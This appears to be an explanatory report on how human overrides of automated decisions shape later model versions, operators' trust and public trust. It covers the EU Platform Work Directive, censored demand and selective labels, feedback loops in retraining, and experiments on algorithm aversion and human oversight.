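Most of these overrides came from people whose job already let them change something. A delivery rider whose account stops working at midnight may have nobody to ask. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, aims to change this for people who work through digital labour platforms. Its rules on algorithmic management also protect those who are genuinely self-employed. They entitle a worker to:

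- written information about automated monitoring and decision-making, which National Law Review says must arrive by the first working day, before significant changes and whenever the worker asks
- an explanation of an automated decision, with written reasons if the platform suspends the account or refuses payment
- a human review of such a decision, with a written reply within two weeks
- a human decision on whether to suspend or close the account.

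Like the EU AI Act, the directive requires human oversight. Platforms must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and must not punish them for doing so. Without this protection, staff might hesitate to make decisions that cost the platform money. At least every two years, platforms must also involve workers' representatives in an evaluation of how automated decisions affect workers.

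The directive also limits what the software can learn from. Human Rights Watch notes that platforms may not monitor workers' private conversations, track workers off duty or try to predict whether they will join a union. Platforms also may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

The directive also covers employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that these facts include the use of automated monitoring and decision-making, and that they count whatever the contract says. An ordinary warehouse that uses software to schedule its own staff generally falls outside the directive.

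Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only four met the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (444, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, still hadn't published a draft law. Poland's draft, published in August, goes further than the directive requires, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). The European Commission can now take late countries to court, which can lead to fines.

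A rider's rights therefore depend on the country. In Italy, the new rights should be part of national law. In Germany, a rider generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, because a directive binds governments until they pass their own laws. Existing national law still protects that rider, as do the EU's data-protection rules, which give people some rights against fully automated decisions.

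Even a successful review may correct the decision but not the data behind it. Suppose a platform suspends a rider after six late deliveries, and a reviewer restores the account because a bridge closure caused the delays. If the deliveries stay in the rider's record as ordinary delays, the software that assigns orders may keep giving the best ones to other riders.

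## How overrides change the next version of a model

An override can affect later decisions too, because the software logs the result and the next version of the model trains on it. The effect depends on which number the software logs and whether the override prevented anyone from seeing what would have happened without it.

### The shop after ten weeks

Suppose customers want exactly 100 loaves every week, and the bread shop's model forecasts the last figure the software logged. The first forecast is 100, and the manager changes every forecast by the same percentage.

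| Figure logged as demand | Manager's habit | Order in week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Adds 20% | 120 | 144 | 173 | 619 |
| Sales | Cuts 20% | 80 | 64 | 51 | 11 |
| Sales | Adds 20% | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| True demand | Cuts 20% | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If a shop's customers want 100 loaves, the effect of a manager's override depends on what the software logs. If it logs orders, a manager who adds 20% each week is adding it to a forecast that already includes last week's 20%. If it logs sales and the manager cuts the order to 80, the shop sells out and 80 is recorded as demand. Demand for the other 20 loaves is a censored outcome, because the manager's decision kept the till from recording it. Adding 20% doesn't cause this problem, because the shop then has enough bread to meet the full demand. If the software can recover true demand, the forecast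 stays at 100 whatever the manager does.

Sales figures also make the harmful override look good. In week 1, the model forecasts 100 loaves, the manager orders 80 and the till records 80 sales. The value added is 20 loaves when measured against sales, but −20 when measured against demand. A company that judges overrides by censored sales will therefore encourage managers to keep cutting orders.

If a model uses more history, its forecast falls more slowly. When the forecast moves only a tenth of the way towards each new figure, the cuts lower it by 2% a week, and it halves in about 34 weeks. That leaves more time to notice the problem, but a slow decline is also easier to mistake for a real loss of customers.

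### Recovering censored demand

Random variation in demand can start the same decline without an override. If demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 loaves and the shop stocks 100, it sells 80, 100 or 100, an average of 93. If the shop keeps setting its order to average sales, it next orders 93, average sales fall to 89, and the order keeps shrinking towards 80.

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, analyse this pattern at airlines. An airline may use past high-fare sales to decide how many seats to reserve for high-fare passengers. If it ignores that cheap tickets reduce those sales, it reserves too few seats, sells more cheap tickets and records even fewer high-fare sales.

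A person can stop the downward spiral in stock by raising the forecasts. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows that stock keeps falling under a standard forecasting model once stockouts begin, but calls the result unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecasts. An upward correction also gives the model data it lacks, from a week when the shop had enough stock to reveal demand.

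Recorded sales are

$$S = \min(D, x)$$

where $D$ is demand and $x$ is the stock. A sold-out day shows only that demand was at least $x$. The Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from survival analysis, moves the weight of each sold-out day to the days with higher sales. For example, suppose a shop sells 80, 90, 100 and 130 loaves on four days and sells out only on the third. The simple average is 100. Moving the third day's weight to the fourth gives an estimate of 107.5. If the shop had never stocked more than 100 loaves, there would be no higher figure to receive that weight.

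Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculate how much a few well-stocked days help. They measure regret, the extra expected cost compared with the best order someone could place if they knew how demand varies. Without such days, the method's worst-case regret stops improving after a few dozen observations. With 50 observations, replacing one with a day of ample stock reduces worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five reduces it by about 61%. An ordinary shop may gain less, since these are worst cases. Another method did almost as well using only sales and stock levels, with no separate flag for lost sales, so the stock level is the essential figure to log.

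Hourly records help too. In *FreshRetailNet-50K*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied fresh food at 898 stores in China, where the share of products out of stock rose from below 2% after the morning delivery to 26% by 8 p.m. They kept the recorded sales for hours with stock and estimated demand for the other hours from promotions, weather and similar information. Forecasts trained on raw sales were 7.37% too low, while those trained on the estimated demand had almost no bias. Nobody knows the true demand during a stockout, so the researchers tested their estimates by hiding sales from hours with stock. Demand may be harder to estimate during real stockouts, since unusually high demand causes some of them.

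### Human choices taken for ground truth

A company that logs a manager's order as demand assumes that the manager is right. Companies make the same assumption when the true answer is too expensive to find and they train a model on employees' decisions instead. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on doctors' diagnoses. If the company also tests the model by how often it agrees with doctors, it can't tell whether the model and the doctors are improving or repeating each other's mistakes.

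To study this loop, Sühr and colleagues recruited 1,408 people to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, a puzzle with a known best answer. People achieved 89% of the best possible value with advice from a model that achieved 72%. With advice from a 92% model, they beat it by only 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance. If each new model copied people's answers perfectly, quality would rise to about 92% and stop there. It could have risen further if people had always submitted the better of their own answer and the model's, which they could easily compare on screen.

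However, the researchers didn't retrain any model on these answers. They trained all six on optimal solutions and inferred what repeated retraining would do. The puzzle also makes improvement easy, because people can see the value of each answer. Doctors usually can't, and if they made a model's diagnoses worse on average, retraining on those diagnoses would make each new version worse.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) repeatedly retrained a model on plans that earlier versions had written. The researchers discarded plans that didn't solve the task, and performance more than doubled within five generations. If users instead choose which outputs to keep, their choices act as an implicit reward, which the paper warns developers may find difficult to control.

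*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes software at a company that checks shipping documents. The software proposes answers, and human auditors review every case. Their decisions become the ground truth for improving the software, and cases in which it is confident can later skip review. This saves work, but if an auditor approves a wrong suggestion out of habit, the mistake becomes part of the ground truth, and nobody may catch it once similar cases skip review.

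Few studies seem to retrain a forecasting or decision model on people's overrides and follow it through several versions, even in 2025 and 2026. Robotics has more evidence because takeovers there often become training data. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) tests ways to remove one user's corrections from a robot's policy. Deleting that person's examples isn't enough, because later users correct behaviour that earlier users taught. In tests with users who took over the robot, retraining on the remaining corrections in one mixed batch failed because it lost their order. Replaying the sessions in order fixed that problem, but the other users' corrections could still carry some of the removed person's influence.

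### Outcomes seen only for the chosen action

Data have selective labels when they contain outcomes only for the cases someone accepted. *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (Nasraoui and Shafto, 2016) explains how this makes learning one-sided in recommendation systems. A system that shows only what it expects people to like can discover that a recommended item was bad, but not that a hidden one was good. Lenders have the same problem. A loan officer who approves some applicants the model would refuse supplies some of the missing outcomes, while one who only adds refusals leaves more outcomes unknown.

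Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how far retraining can go wrong. In a lending version of their example, 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, and everyone would repay. The model has one parameter, which can raise B's score and lower A's by the same amount, but not the reverse. If the model were trained on everyone's outcomes, the best setting would give both groups the same score. But if an early version favours B even slightly, the lender accepts only B and sees only B's repayments. Retraining then raises B's score and lowers A's as far as the model allows. Real models are rarely this crude, but a lender with a perfect repayment record could still be refusing 90% of its good customers.

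The proposed remedy gives each refused applicant a range for the probability of repayment and trains the model against roughly the worst case within that range. For a simple scoring model, the error this adds to one round of retraining is at most proportional to the share of applicants refused times the average width of their ranges. If the lender refuses 30% of applicants and the ranges are 0.2 wide, that product is 0.06. If the lender knows nothing about the refused applicants, the ranges are 1 wide and the product is 0.3. In a lending simulation, the method closely matched retraining with every outcome known. The guarantee holds only if the ranges contain the true probabilities, and past data may not show whether they do.

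### Failures that someone prevented

People also intervene to prevent a predicted event. Valdrighi and colleagues mention a high-risk prediction that leads to early treatment and helps prevent the disease. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients would fall ill without treatment, but the model flags all 100, doctors treat them and only 10 fall ill. The next version learns from these outcomes that such patients have a 10% risk, and stops flagging them. If doctors then stop treating them, 40 out of 100 fall ill, and the version after that flags them again.

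Logging the treatment helps the model distinguish patients who are at low risk from those who are at low risk only when treated. But if doctors treat every patient in the second group, the data includes no similar untreated patients for comparison. A robot's data has the same gap if its operator always brakes in time, because the log shows no collisions even on a dangerous route.

The gap in recorded outcomes is especially serious for patients after cardiac arrest, the subject of *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026). Treatment decisions determine whether anyone finds out if a patient would have recovered. Those decisions depend on the prognosis that the model is meant to help with, and possibly on bedside observations missing from the data. The study uses experts' judgements of what would have happened, but doesn't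 try to produce one correct set of outcomes for all patients.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

A standard correction for selective labels gives more weight to outcomes that were unlikely to enter the data. If $d = 1$ means that the decision allowed an outcome to be observed in a case with features $x$, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{P(d = 1 \mid x)}$$

Suppose a lender has 100 salaried and 100 self-employed applicants. It approves 80 salaried applicants, of whom 72 repay, and 20 self-employed applicants, of whom 10 repay. The repayment rate among approved applicants is 82%. If each approved applicant is weighted by the inverse of their group's approval rate, the weights are $1/0.8 = 1.25$ and $1/0.2 = 5$. The 72 then count as 90 and the 10 as 50, so the estimated repayment rate for all 200 applicants is 70%.

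If the lender approved only one self-employed applicant, that person would stand for all 100, and the group's estimated repayment rate would be either 0% or 100%. If it approved none, the weight would be $1/0$ and there would be no outcome to multiply. In the shop, a manager who overrides every bank-holiday order leaves no record of what would have happened under the model's recommendation, however many years of data the shop collects.

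Weighting also fails when people act on information missing from the data. If the lender approved the 20 self-employed applicants who made the best impression in an interview, they probably repay more often than the others would, and counting each of them five times doesn't correct for that difference. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates by assuming that neither problem exists. When decision-makers have unrecorded information, it can only give a range, and only for certain measures of performance.

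One alternative is to use disagreement between people. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) trains a model this way, using the same kind of variation that let the bail researchers estimate missing outcomes. This method provides little information about cases that everyone refuses.

For those cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes treating the experts' shared judgement as the outcome. The researchers tested this on reports to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. The county knew the outcome only if a worker had sent the report for investigation. When the estimated chance of investigation was below 5%, the researchers recorded the case as a negative outcome. This made no difference to overall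 performance on the real data, probably because few cases fell below 5%. On partly artificial data, it corrected a model that had performed badly on reports that workers confidently and correctly dismissed.

This solution again treats human choices as ground truth, so it works only if people agree because they are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead agree because they share a misconception or bias. In that case, the method would teach the model the shared error as fact.

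### Pinterest's random slice of traffic

A company can also avoid the zero probabilities by sometimes acting at random. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example from the image-sharing site, which trained its first ranking model on people's reactions to unranked suggestions. The model made people over 30% more likely to save and click results. Over the following months, though, the logs covered only images that this model had ranked highly. When engineers trained a new model with the same features on the latest data, it couldn't beat the old one.

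Liu and colleagues then set aside a small percentage of traffic for random suggestions in random order. They showed these to each user on only a few searches to limit the annoyance. Models trained on this small sample performed better than models trained on the larger, biased logs, though they don't give the size of the improvement.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) used simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* and found that repeated retraining on data shaped by recommendations made users' choices more alike but no more useful to them. Burghardt and Lerman (2021) found in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* that occasional random recommendations made a simulated system more accurate and more stable.

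The bread shop could similarly choose a few weeks at random to follow the model exactly and a few to stock extra bread. Showing a random picture on Pinterest or wasting 20 loaves does little harm. Assigning medical treatment or detention at random could seriously hurt people, so hospitals and courts will often have to rely on weaker evidence.

### When the loop settles

Valdrighi and colleagues restate a general condition, proved by Perdomo and colleagues, under which repeated retraining settles on one model:

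$$\frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

$\epsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes, $\beta$ limits how strongly the training signal responds to the data, and $\gamma$ describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The result assumes every outcome is visible, but it still applies to the shop if we treat the logged figure as the outcome. With squared error, $\beta/\gamma$ is 1. When the manager cuts 20% and the software logs sales, $\epsilon$ is 0.8, so the loop settles. When the manager adds 20% and the software logs orders, $\epsilon$ is 1.2, and the numbers grow without limit.

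But the first loop settles at zero. The shop forecasts no sales, orders nothing and sells nothing, so every forecast is correct. Stability therefore doesn't show that a model is good.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, ask a narrower question, which is how much a bias can grow when a model trains partly on its own labels. In each round, the dataset gains $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model. If training adds at most $\delta$ to the bias already in the data, the total increase never exceeds

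$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With 1,000 human and 4,000 model labels per round and a $\delta$ of 2 percentage points, the limit is 10 points. We can check this by supposing the increase has settled at $b$. The model labels, which are four fifths of the new data, carry it forward, and training adds 2 points, so $b = 0.8b + 2$ and $b = 10$. With equal numbers of human and model labels, the limit falls to 4 points, and with no human labels there is no limit.

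The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small, which depends on how the model chooses its labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of health workers that the model cannot tell apart, where two thirds show nurses and one third show doctors. A model that always picks the more likely answer labels everyone a nurse. Adding 300 such labels to a dataset of 200 nurses and 100 doctors would raise the share labeled as nurses from 67% to 83%. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses would keep the share at 67%, though it would still mislabel many individuals.

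In their experiments, an image classifier stayed stable, but gender bias grew in another image task and toxicity grew in generated text. Generating text by sampling from the model's probabilities was much more stable than generating it by searching for the most likely text.

The human labels in the formula come from people who are not copying the model, so an auditor's approval of a suggestion may belong partly in $k$. To keep $m$ from shrinking unnoticed, a company could have auditors judge a random sample of cases before they see the model's suggestions.

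### What an override record contains

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that engineers be able to trace every model update to a specific human correction or decision. New corrections would first go into a separate memory that guides the system without changing its parameters, so people could easily undo them. They would become training data only once enough had accumulated.

Tracing an update requires a record made at the time of the override. The table uses the street fair as its example. The manager ordered 140 loaves for the fair, but customers wanted 150.

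| Entry | In the shop | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version trained last Sunday | Nobody knows which model the manager corrected |
| Recommendation | 100 loaves | Nobody can calculate whether the override helped |
| Executed action | 140 loaves ordered and delivered | Retraining may link the sales to the wrong order |
| Reason | Street fair on Saturday | The model may expect the same demand next week |
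| Outcome | 140 sold, shelf empty at 3 p.m. | The model may take 140 for demand |

If several people correct the same model, the record should identify who made each correction and preserve the order of the corrections, as the robot experiments show. If the company randomises some decisions, it should log the probability of each choice so that it can calculate the weights instead of estimating them. It should also note whether the person saw the recommendation before deciding.

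The reason for an override must also reach the data used for retraining. For the delivery rider whose account a reviewer restored, that means attaching "bridge closure" to all six late deliveries as well as to the decision about the account.

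## How intervention changes an operator's trust

An operator who overrides a recommendation may never find out whether it was right, so a mistaken opinion of the system can go uncorrected. People are also more willing to use a forecast they can change, but having to correct a system's mistakes can lower their opinion of it.

### Stated trust, reliance and calibration

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, and reliance is how often they follow it. Trust is calibrated when people rely on the system where it is good and override it where it is bad. In *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) warns that use alone doesn't show whether trust is calibrated.

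For example, suppose three inspectors each pass or fail 100 parts with advice from software that is right about 80 of them.

| Inspector | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Overrides 20 parts at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Overrides mostly errors | 75 | 5 | 80 | 90 |

The last two inspectors rely on the software equally often, but one makes 22 more correct decisions. A company that records only the override rate can't tell them apart.

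### Letting people adjust a forecast

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a human. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that it was especially strong after people had seen the algorithm make a mistake, even if they had also seen humans make larger ones. Participants thought people were better at learning from mistakes and noticing exceptions, which suggested that they disliked being unable to step in when the algorithm seemed wrong.

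Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) by asking people to predict how 20 real students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants knew that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more for accurate forecasts. One group had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts. Other groups had the same choice but could change the model's forecasts, some by up to 10 percentiles each and others by replacing 10 of the 20. Two more experiments varied the task and the limits on changes.

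| Participants | Task | Chose a model they couldn't change | Chose a model they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 | Students' test results | 32% | 73–76% |
| 1,040 | Ranking US states by airline passengers | 47% | 75–77% |
| 816 | Students' test results | 47% | 68–71% |

The amount of control hardly affected whether people chose the model. In the third experiment, 71% chose it when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% did when the limit was 2. People who could change forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by only 5 percentiles on average.

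A fourth experiment measured how 818 people's trust changed with experience. Participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned their average error and chose a method for the next ten. After learning the error, those who had used the model unchanged became less satisfied with the method and less confident in it. Those who could adjust the forecasts showed no significant drop in either, although their forecasts were no more accurate. They also had more confidence in the model than in themselves, while the reverse was true of the first group. In the second round, 30% of those who could adjust the forecasts in the first round chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of the first group.

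Dietvorst and colleagues count this tolerance of errors as a benefit, which it was here, because the model was worth using. But trust that barely responds to evidence of errors isn't well calibrated. If the model had become worse, the people who could adjust it might have taken longer to notice.

### Control and explanation

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Of their 280 participants, 180 had to decide whether to use a model that was off by about 80 bicycles on average. When they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose it, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't.

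Some participants also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's predictions. The graphs had no significant effect on whether participants chose the model. Of those who saw them, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of the others. However, the sample was too small to rule out an important effect. The 95% margin of error on this difference is about 14 percentage points, so the graphs might have lowered use of the model by as much as 11 points or raised it by as much as 18. Participants also saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, so they may not have studied them closely.

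### When correcting a system lowers trust in it

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found the opposite effect. They showed 153 people 90 photographs in which software had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand, with errors in 18 of the photographs. All participants judged whether the boxes in each photograph were correct. About half also had to fix the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and believed that the system would learn from their corrections.

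The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate. Honeycutt and colleagues found no sign that this effect depended on whether accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. But with only about 25 people in each version of the experiment, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants noticed when the system improved, but this didn't significantly raise their trust.

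Both groups had to identify the same errors, so seeing more errors can't explain the result. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing an error makes it more memorable, and that people may resent the extra work.

This can be true even though people prefer a forecast they can adjust. A face without a box is plainly a mistake, but someone who changes a student's predicted result doesn't know whether the original was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants only their average error, after a full round of forecasts. Adjusting the forecasts was also optional and changed the ones that determined participants' pay, whereas correcting the boxes was compulsory and supposedly trained the system.

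The two experiments also measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly recorded which method people chose, while Honeycutt and colleagues asked people to rate the system. A person can prefer a system that allows corrections and still rate it poorly. But this difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because people who could make changes also reported more confidence in the fourth forecasting experiment.

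None of these experiments compared optional with compulsory correction, so the explanation is untested. If it is right, an operator who has to rescue a robot every few minutes may trust it less even as the corrections improve it. A shop manager who can change a forecast but rarely needs to may become more willing to use it.

### When an override hides the answer

A doctor who rejects a machine's advice to take a biopsy may not find out whether the patient had the disease. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, use a mathematical model to study how this affects trust. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, and learns about it only from patients who have a biopsy. After each one, she updates $b$, the probability she gives to the machine being better:

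$$\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{1-b_{\text{new}}} = \frac{b_{\text{old}}}{1-b_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{P(\text{advice} \mid \text{outcome, better machine})}{P(\text{advice} \mid \text{outcome, worse machine})}$$

Suppose a doctor starts with a 50% belief that a machine is the better of two types. The better type would recommend a biopsy for 90% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, while the worse type would recommend one for 60% and 40%. A correct biopsy recommendation then multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, and a false alarm multiplies them by $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$.

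| Patient | Machine's advice | Doctor's decision | What she learns | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biopsy | Biopsy | Disease | 60% |
| 2 | Biopsy | Biopsy | No disease | 43% |
| 3 | Biopsy | Biopsy | No disease | 27% |
| 4 | Biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing | 27% |
| 5 | No biopsy | Biopsy | No disease | 33% |

Suppose the fourth patient had the disease. If the doctor had followed the machine, her belief would have risen to 36%. Instead it stays at 27%, and she has no new reason to trust the next recommendation. With the fifth patient, she orders a biopsy the machine advised against, discovers that the machine was right and trusts it slightly more. How much she learns from an override therefore depends on whether it leads to a biopsy.

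The problem is worse when the disease is rare. If 10 of 100 patients have it, a better machine recommends biopsies for 9 of them and for 18 healthy patients. A doctor who follows every recommendation sees two false alarms for each case of the disease. If she started from even odds, she would now put the odds at nearly 7,000 to 1 that the machine was worse. But she never sees that it was right about 72 of the 73 patients for whom it advised against a biopsy. If she knew all 100 outcomes, the odds would be about 36,000 to 1 that it was better.

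Once she distrusts the machine, she takes biopsies from the patients she herself suspects have the disease. The results often show that the machine was right to advise against them, so her trust recovers and she follows it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if few enough cases need action, her belief in a better machine rises and falls forever, so mistaken distrust keeps returning but never becomes permanent. In this example, she would settle on trusting the better machine only if more than about 28% of patients had the disease. If more than about 53% had it, she might also end up trusting a worse machine permanently.

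ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, notes that systematic overriding therefore doesn't have to come from algorithm aversion. But the proof describes an idealised doctor, and it doesn't show how often real doctors make this mistake. The idealised doctor also overlooks that she could learn something about the machine without doing any biopsies, just by counting how many it recommends. In the example with 10 sick patients, a better machine would recommend 27 biopsies and a worse one 42.

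### How settled the evidence is

Irlenbusch concludes that people have no general tendency to avoid or prefer algorithms. In one experiment he reviews, people underused agents that outperformed them, whether those agents were human or AI. Some apparent algorithm aversion may therefore be a reluctance to give up control to anyone, which would explain why people found a 2-percentile adjustment almost as attractive as a 10-percentile one. Another study found that performance feedback increased reliance on AI but rarely removed the desire for control.

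Feedback can also reduce algorithm aversion, despite what the 2015 result might suggest. In a forecasting study that Irlenbusch cites, aversion fell as people learned how well the algorithm performed relative to themselves. Another study found that experienced workers were more averse to algorithms because they felt more accountable for the consequences of bad advice. Their aversion may be reasonable if they will take the blame for an error they couldn't have prevented.

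His review is selective and doesn't calculate an average effect. He treats laboratory experiments as evidence of how trust can change, not of how much it will change in a particular workplace. The adjustment effect is the best-supported finding here because it appeared in several experiments and a separate team reproduced it with a new task. But the participants weren't professional forecasters, and they had little at stake. Only one experiment found that compulsory correction reduces trust, so that finding is much less certain.

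### Did more reliance mean better decisions?

Relying more on the models usually improved forecasts in these experiments, because the models were more accurate than most participants. In the bicycle study, the average error was 128.3 bicycles when people couldn't adjust the predictions and 109.5 when they could adjust them within the limit. A third group, which always saw the predictions and could change them freely, had an average error of 100.0. That was still worse than the model's stated error of about 80, although 68 of the 280 participants beat the model.

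Dietvorst and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of where the improvement came from. In the second round of their fourth experiment, the average error was 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10, and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. We can combine these errors with the choice rates from the third experiment, which used the same task:

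- If nobody can change the model and 47% choose it, the average error is $0.47 \times 18.2 + 0.53 \times 24.5 = 21.5$.
- If people can adjust it by up to 10 percentiles and 71% choose it, the average error is $0.71 \times 17.9 + 0.29 \times 24.5 = 19.8$.

Almost all of the improvement comes from having fewer people forecast alone. If everyone had to use the model unchanged, forecasts would miss by only 18.2 percentiles, but people liked that method less. With 71% choosing the model, letting people adjust its forecasts would no longer help if the adjusted forecasts missed by more than 20.3 percentiles. People who could change the forecasts freely missed by 20.25, so allowing unlimited changes would barely help. These figures are approximate, partly because people who chose different methods may have differed in skill.

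People can also rely more on a model without making better decisions. In the airline experiment, 77% of participants chose the model when they could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts, compared with 47% when they could change none, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Limiting the size of changes worked better than limiting their number.

That lesson may not apply at work. The participants had no information that the model lacked, whereas a shop manager may know about a street fair. In the company forecasts, large changes went in the right direction more often than small ones, so a tight limit on the size of changes could block some of the most useful overrides.

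Another option is to show people when to doubt a system. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000. An AI system was right about 32 of the 40 (80%). People without its help averaged 78.0% accuracy, and those who saw only its answers averaged 79.0%. Those who also saw its confidence in each answer averaged 82.5%, slightly better than the AI alone. Those who instead saw its accuracy for similar individuals averaged 81.5%.

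Behzad and colleagues chose the eight errors so that the AI appeared confident in four and uncertain in the other four. Both of the better-informed groups followed fewer of the uncertain errors than people who saw only the AI's answers, but more of the confident ones. Confidence scores can therefore help an operator decide when to override, but they also make the operator less likely to catch a mistake when the system is confident.

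## How intervention changes trust in an institution

An organisation can affect public trust by promising that a person oversees its software, by letting people see that person at work, or by reversing a bad decision. These can have different effects. Someone who applies for a benefit may be reassured to read that an official checks every case, annoyed when the official only repeats the software's answer, and grateful or angrier when the agency reverses its refusal six months later. Researchers have mostly tested the promise, because they can put it in a survey. Evidence on reversals comes mainly from real failures, without a comparison group.

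Few of these studies measure institutional trust directly. Some measure trust in government, others measure whether a decision seems fair or legitimate, and the largest survey of a real reversal covers views of exam qualifications. A person can think one decision unfair and still trust the agency, or think it fair and still distrust the agency.

### Promising human control

People usually prefer some human control. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2020 experiment in Germany by Starke and Lünich. Participants consistently rejected fully autonomous decisions and found decisions by AI less legitimate than decisions by people, but they considered AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers instead of replacing them. The review also describes a 2024 study in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer,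 but didn't make people more willing to use the system again.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when they learn that the government might lose control of its software. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, who each read three short descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and risk assessment in bail decisions. For each topic, the researchers randomly chose which version a person read. Some versions had people doing the work, while others had AI handling routine tasks, with advantages such as greater efficiency. Some of the AI versions also included a paragraph about a risk.

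The table shows the average ratings. Higher numbers mean more trust in government or a stronger feeling of having lost control over its decisions, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

| Description | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI helps, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, but the government comes to depend on the AI | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
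| The same, but people can't fully challenge its decisions | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| The same, but nobody can easily see how it decides | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point but also made people feel less in control. Every description of a risk included the same benefits, so naming the risk must have lowered trust by more than half a point. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of the people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

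The rise in trust may partly reflect the questions' wording. One of the two trust questions asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI would make government work more efficient. They also answered right after reading about a hypothetical system, so the effects might fade within days.

No version of the experiment described an AI whose decisions an official reviews, or one with a good appeals process, so it didn't test human oversight directly. People trusted the government less when they read that they couldn't fully challenge a decision, but that doesn't prove promising them an appeal would restore the trust. They might not believe the promise, or might assume the official will side with the software.

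### Seeing a person involved

*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 43 people in Germany used a self-service kiosk for public services. A researcher secretly played the AI, a common way to test a system before building it. Participants completed a low-stakes task, renewing an identity card, and a higher-stakes one, applying for social housing. For some, the AI decided alone, for others a person supervised it, and for the rest a person decided with the AI's advice.

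Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. This is weak evidence that the arrangements were equally acceptable, because each group had only about 14 people. With groups that small, a difference must be a little over one standard deviation for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Such a study would probably miss an effect like the one in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, where the benefits raised trust by 0.36 standard deviations.

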